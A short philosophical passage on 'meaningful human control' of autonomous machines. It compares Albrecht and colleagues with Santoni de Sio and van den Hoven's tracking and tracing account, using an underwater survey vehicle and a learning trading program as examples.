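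The disagreement with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven is partly about what "meaningful human control" means. Albrecht and colleagues do not apply the term to control over when and how to use a machine, because that leaves the individual decisions to the machine. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing account, design, limits and the decision to deploy can be enough for meaningful human control. Suppose engineers restrict an underwater survey vehicle to a mapped area and program it to surface if it loses its position. The expedition's leader knows that the vehicle cannot recognise fishing nets, and chooses a site without any. Nobody approves the vehicle's turns, but it responds to the reasons that matter there, and the leader can rightly be held responsible for sending it.

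This reply depends on people knowing roughly what the machine will do within its limits. If the leader sent a learning vehicle into unknown waters to find its own way around obstacles, signing the mission plan would not give her control over what it did there. The same is true of a trading program that learns its own strategy under limits that exclude almost nothing. In either case, the owner has to narrow the limits, use the machine only where a failure would harm nobody else, or leave it switched off.
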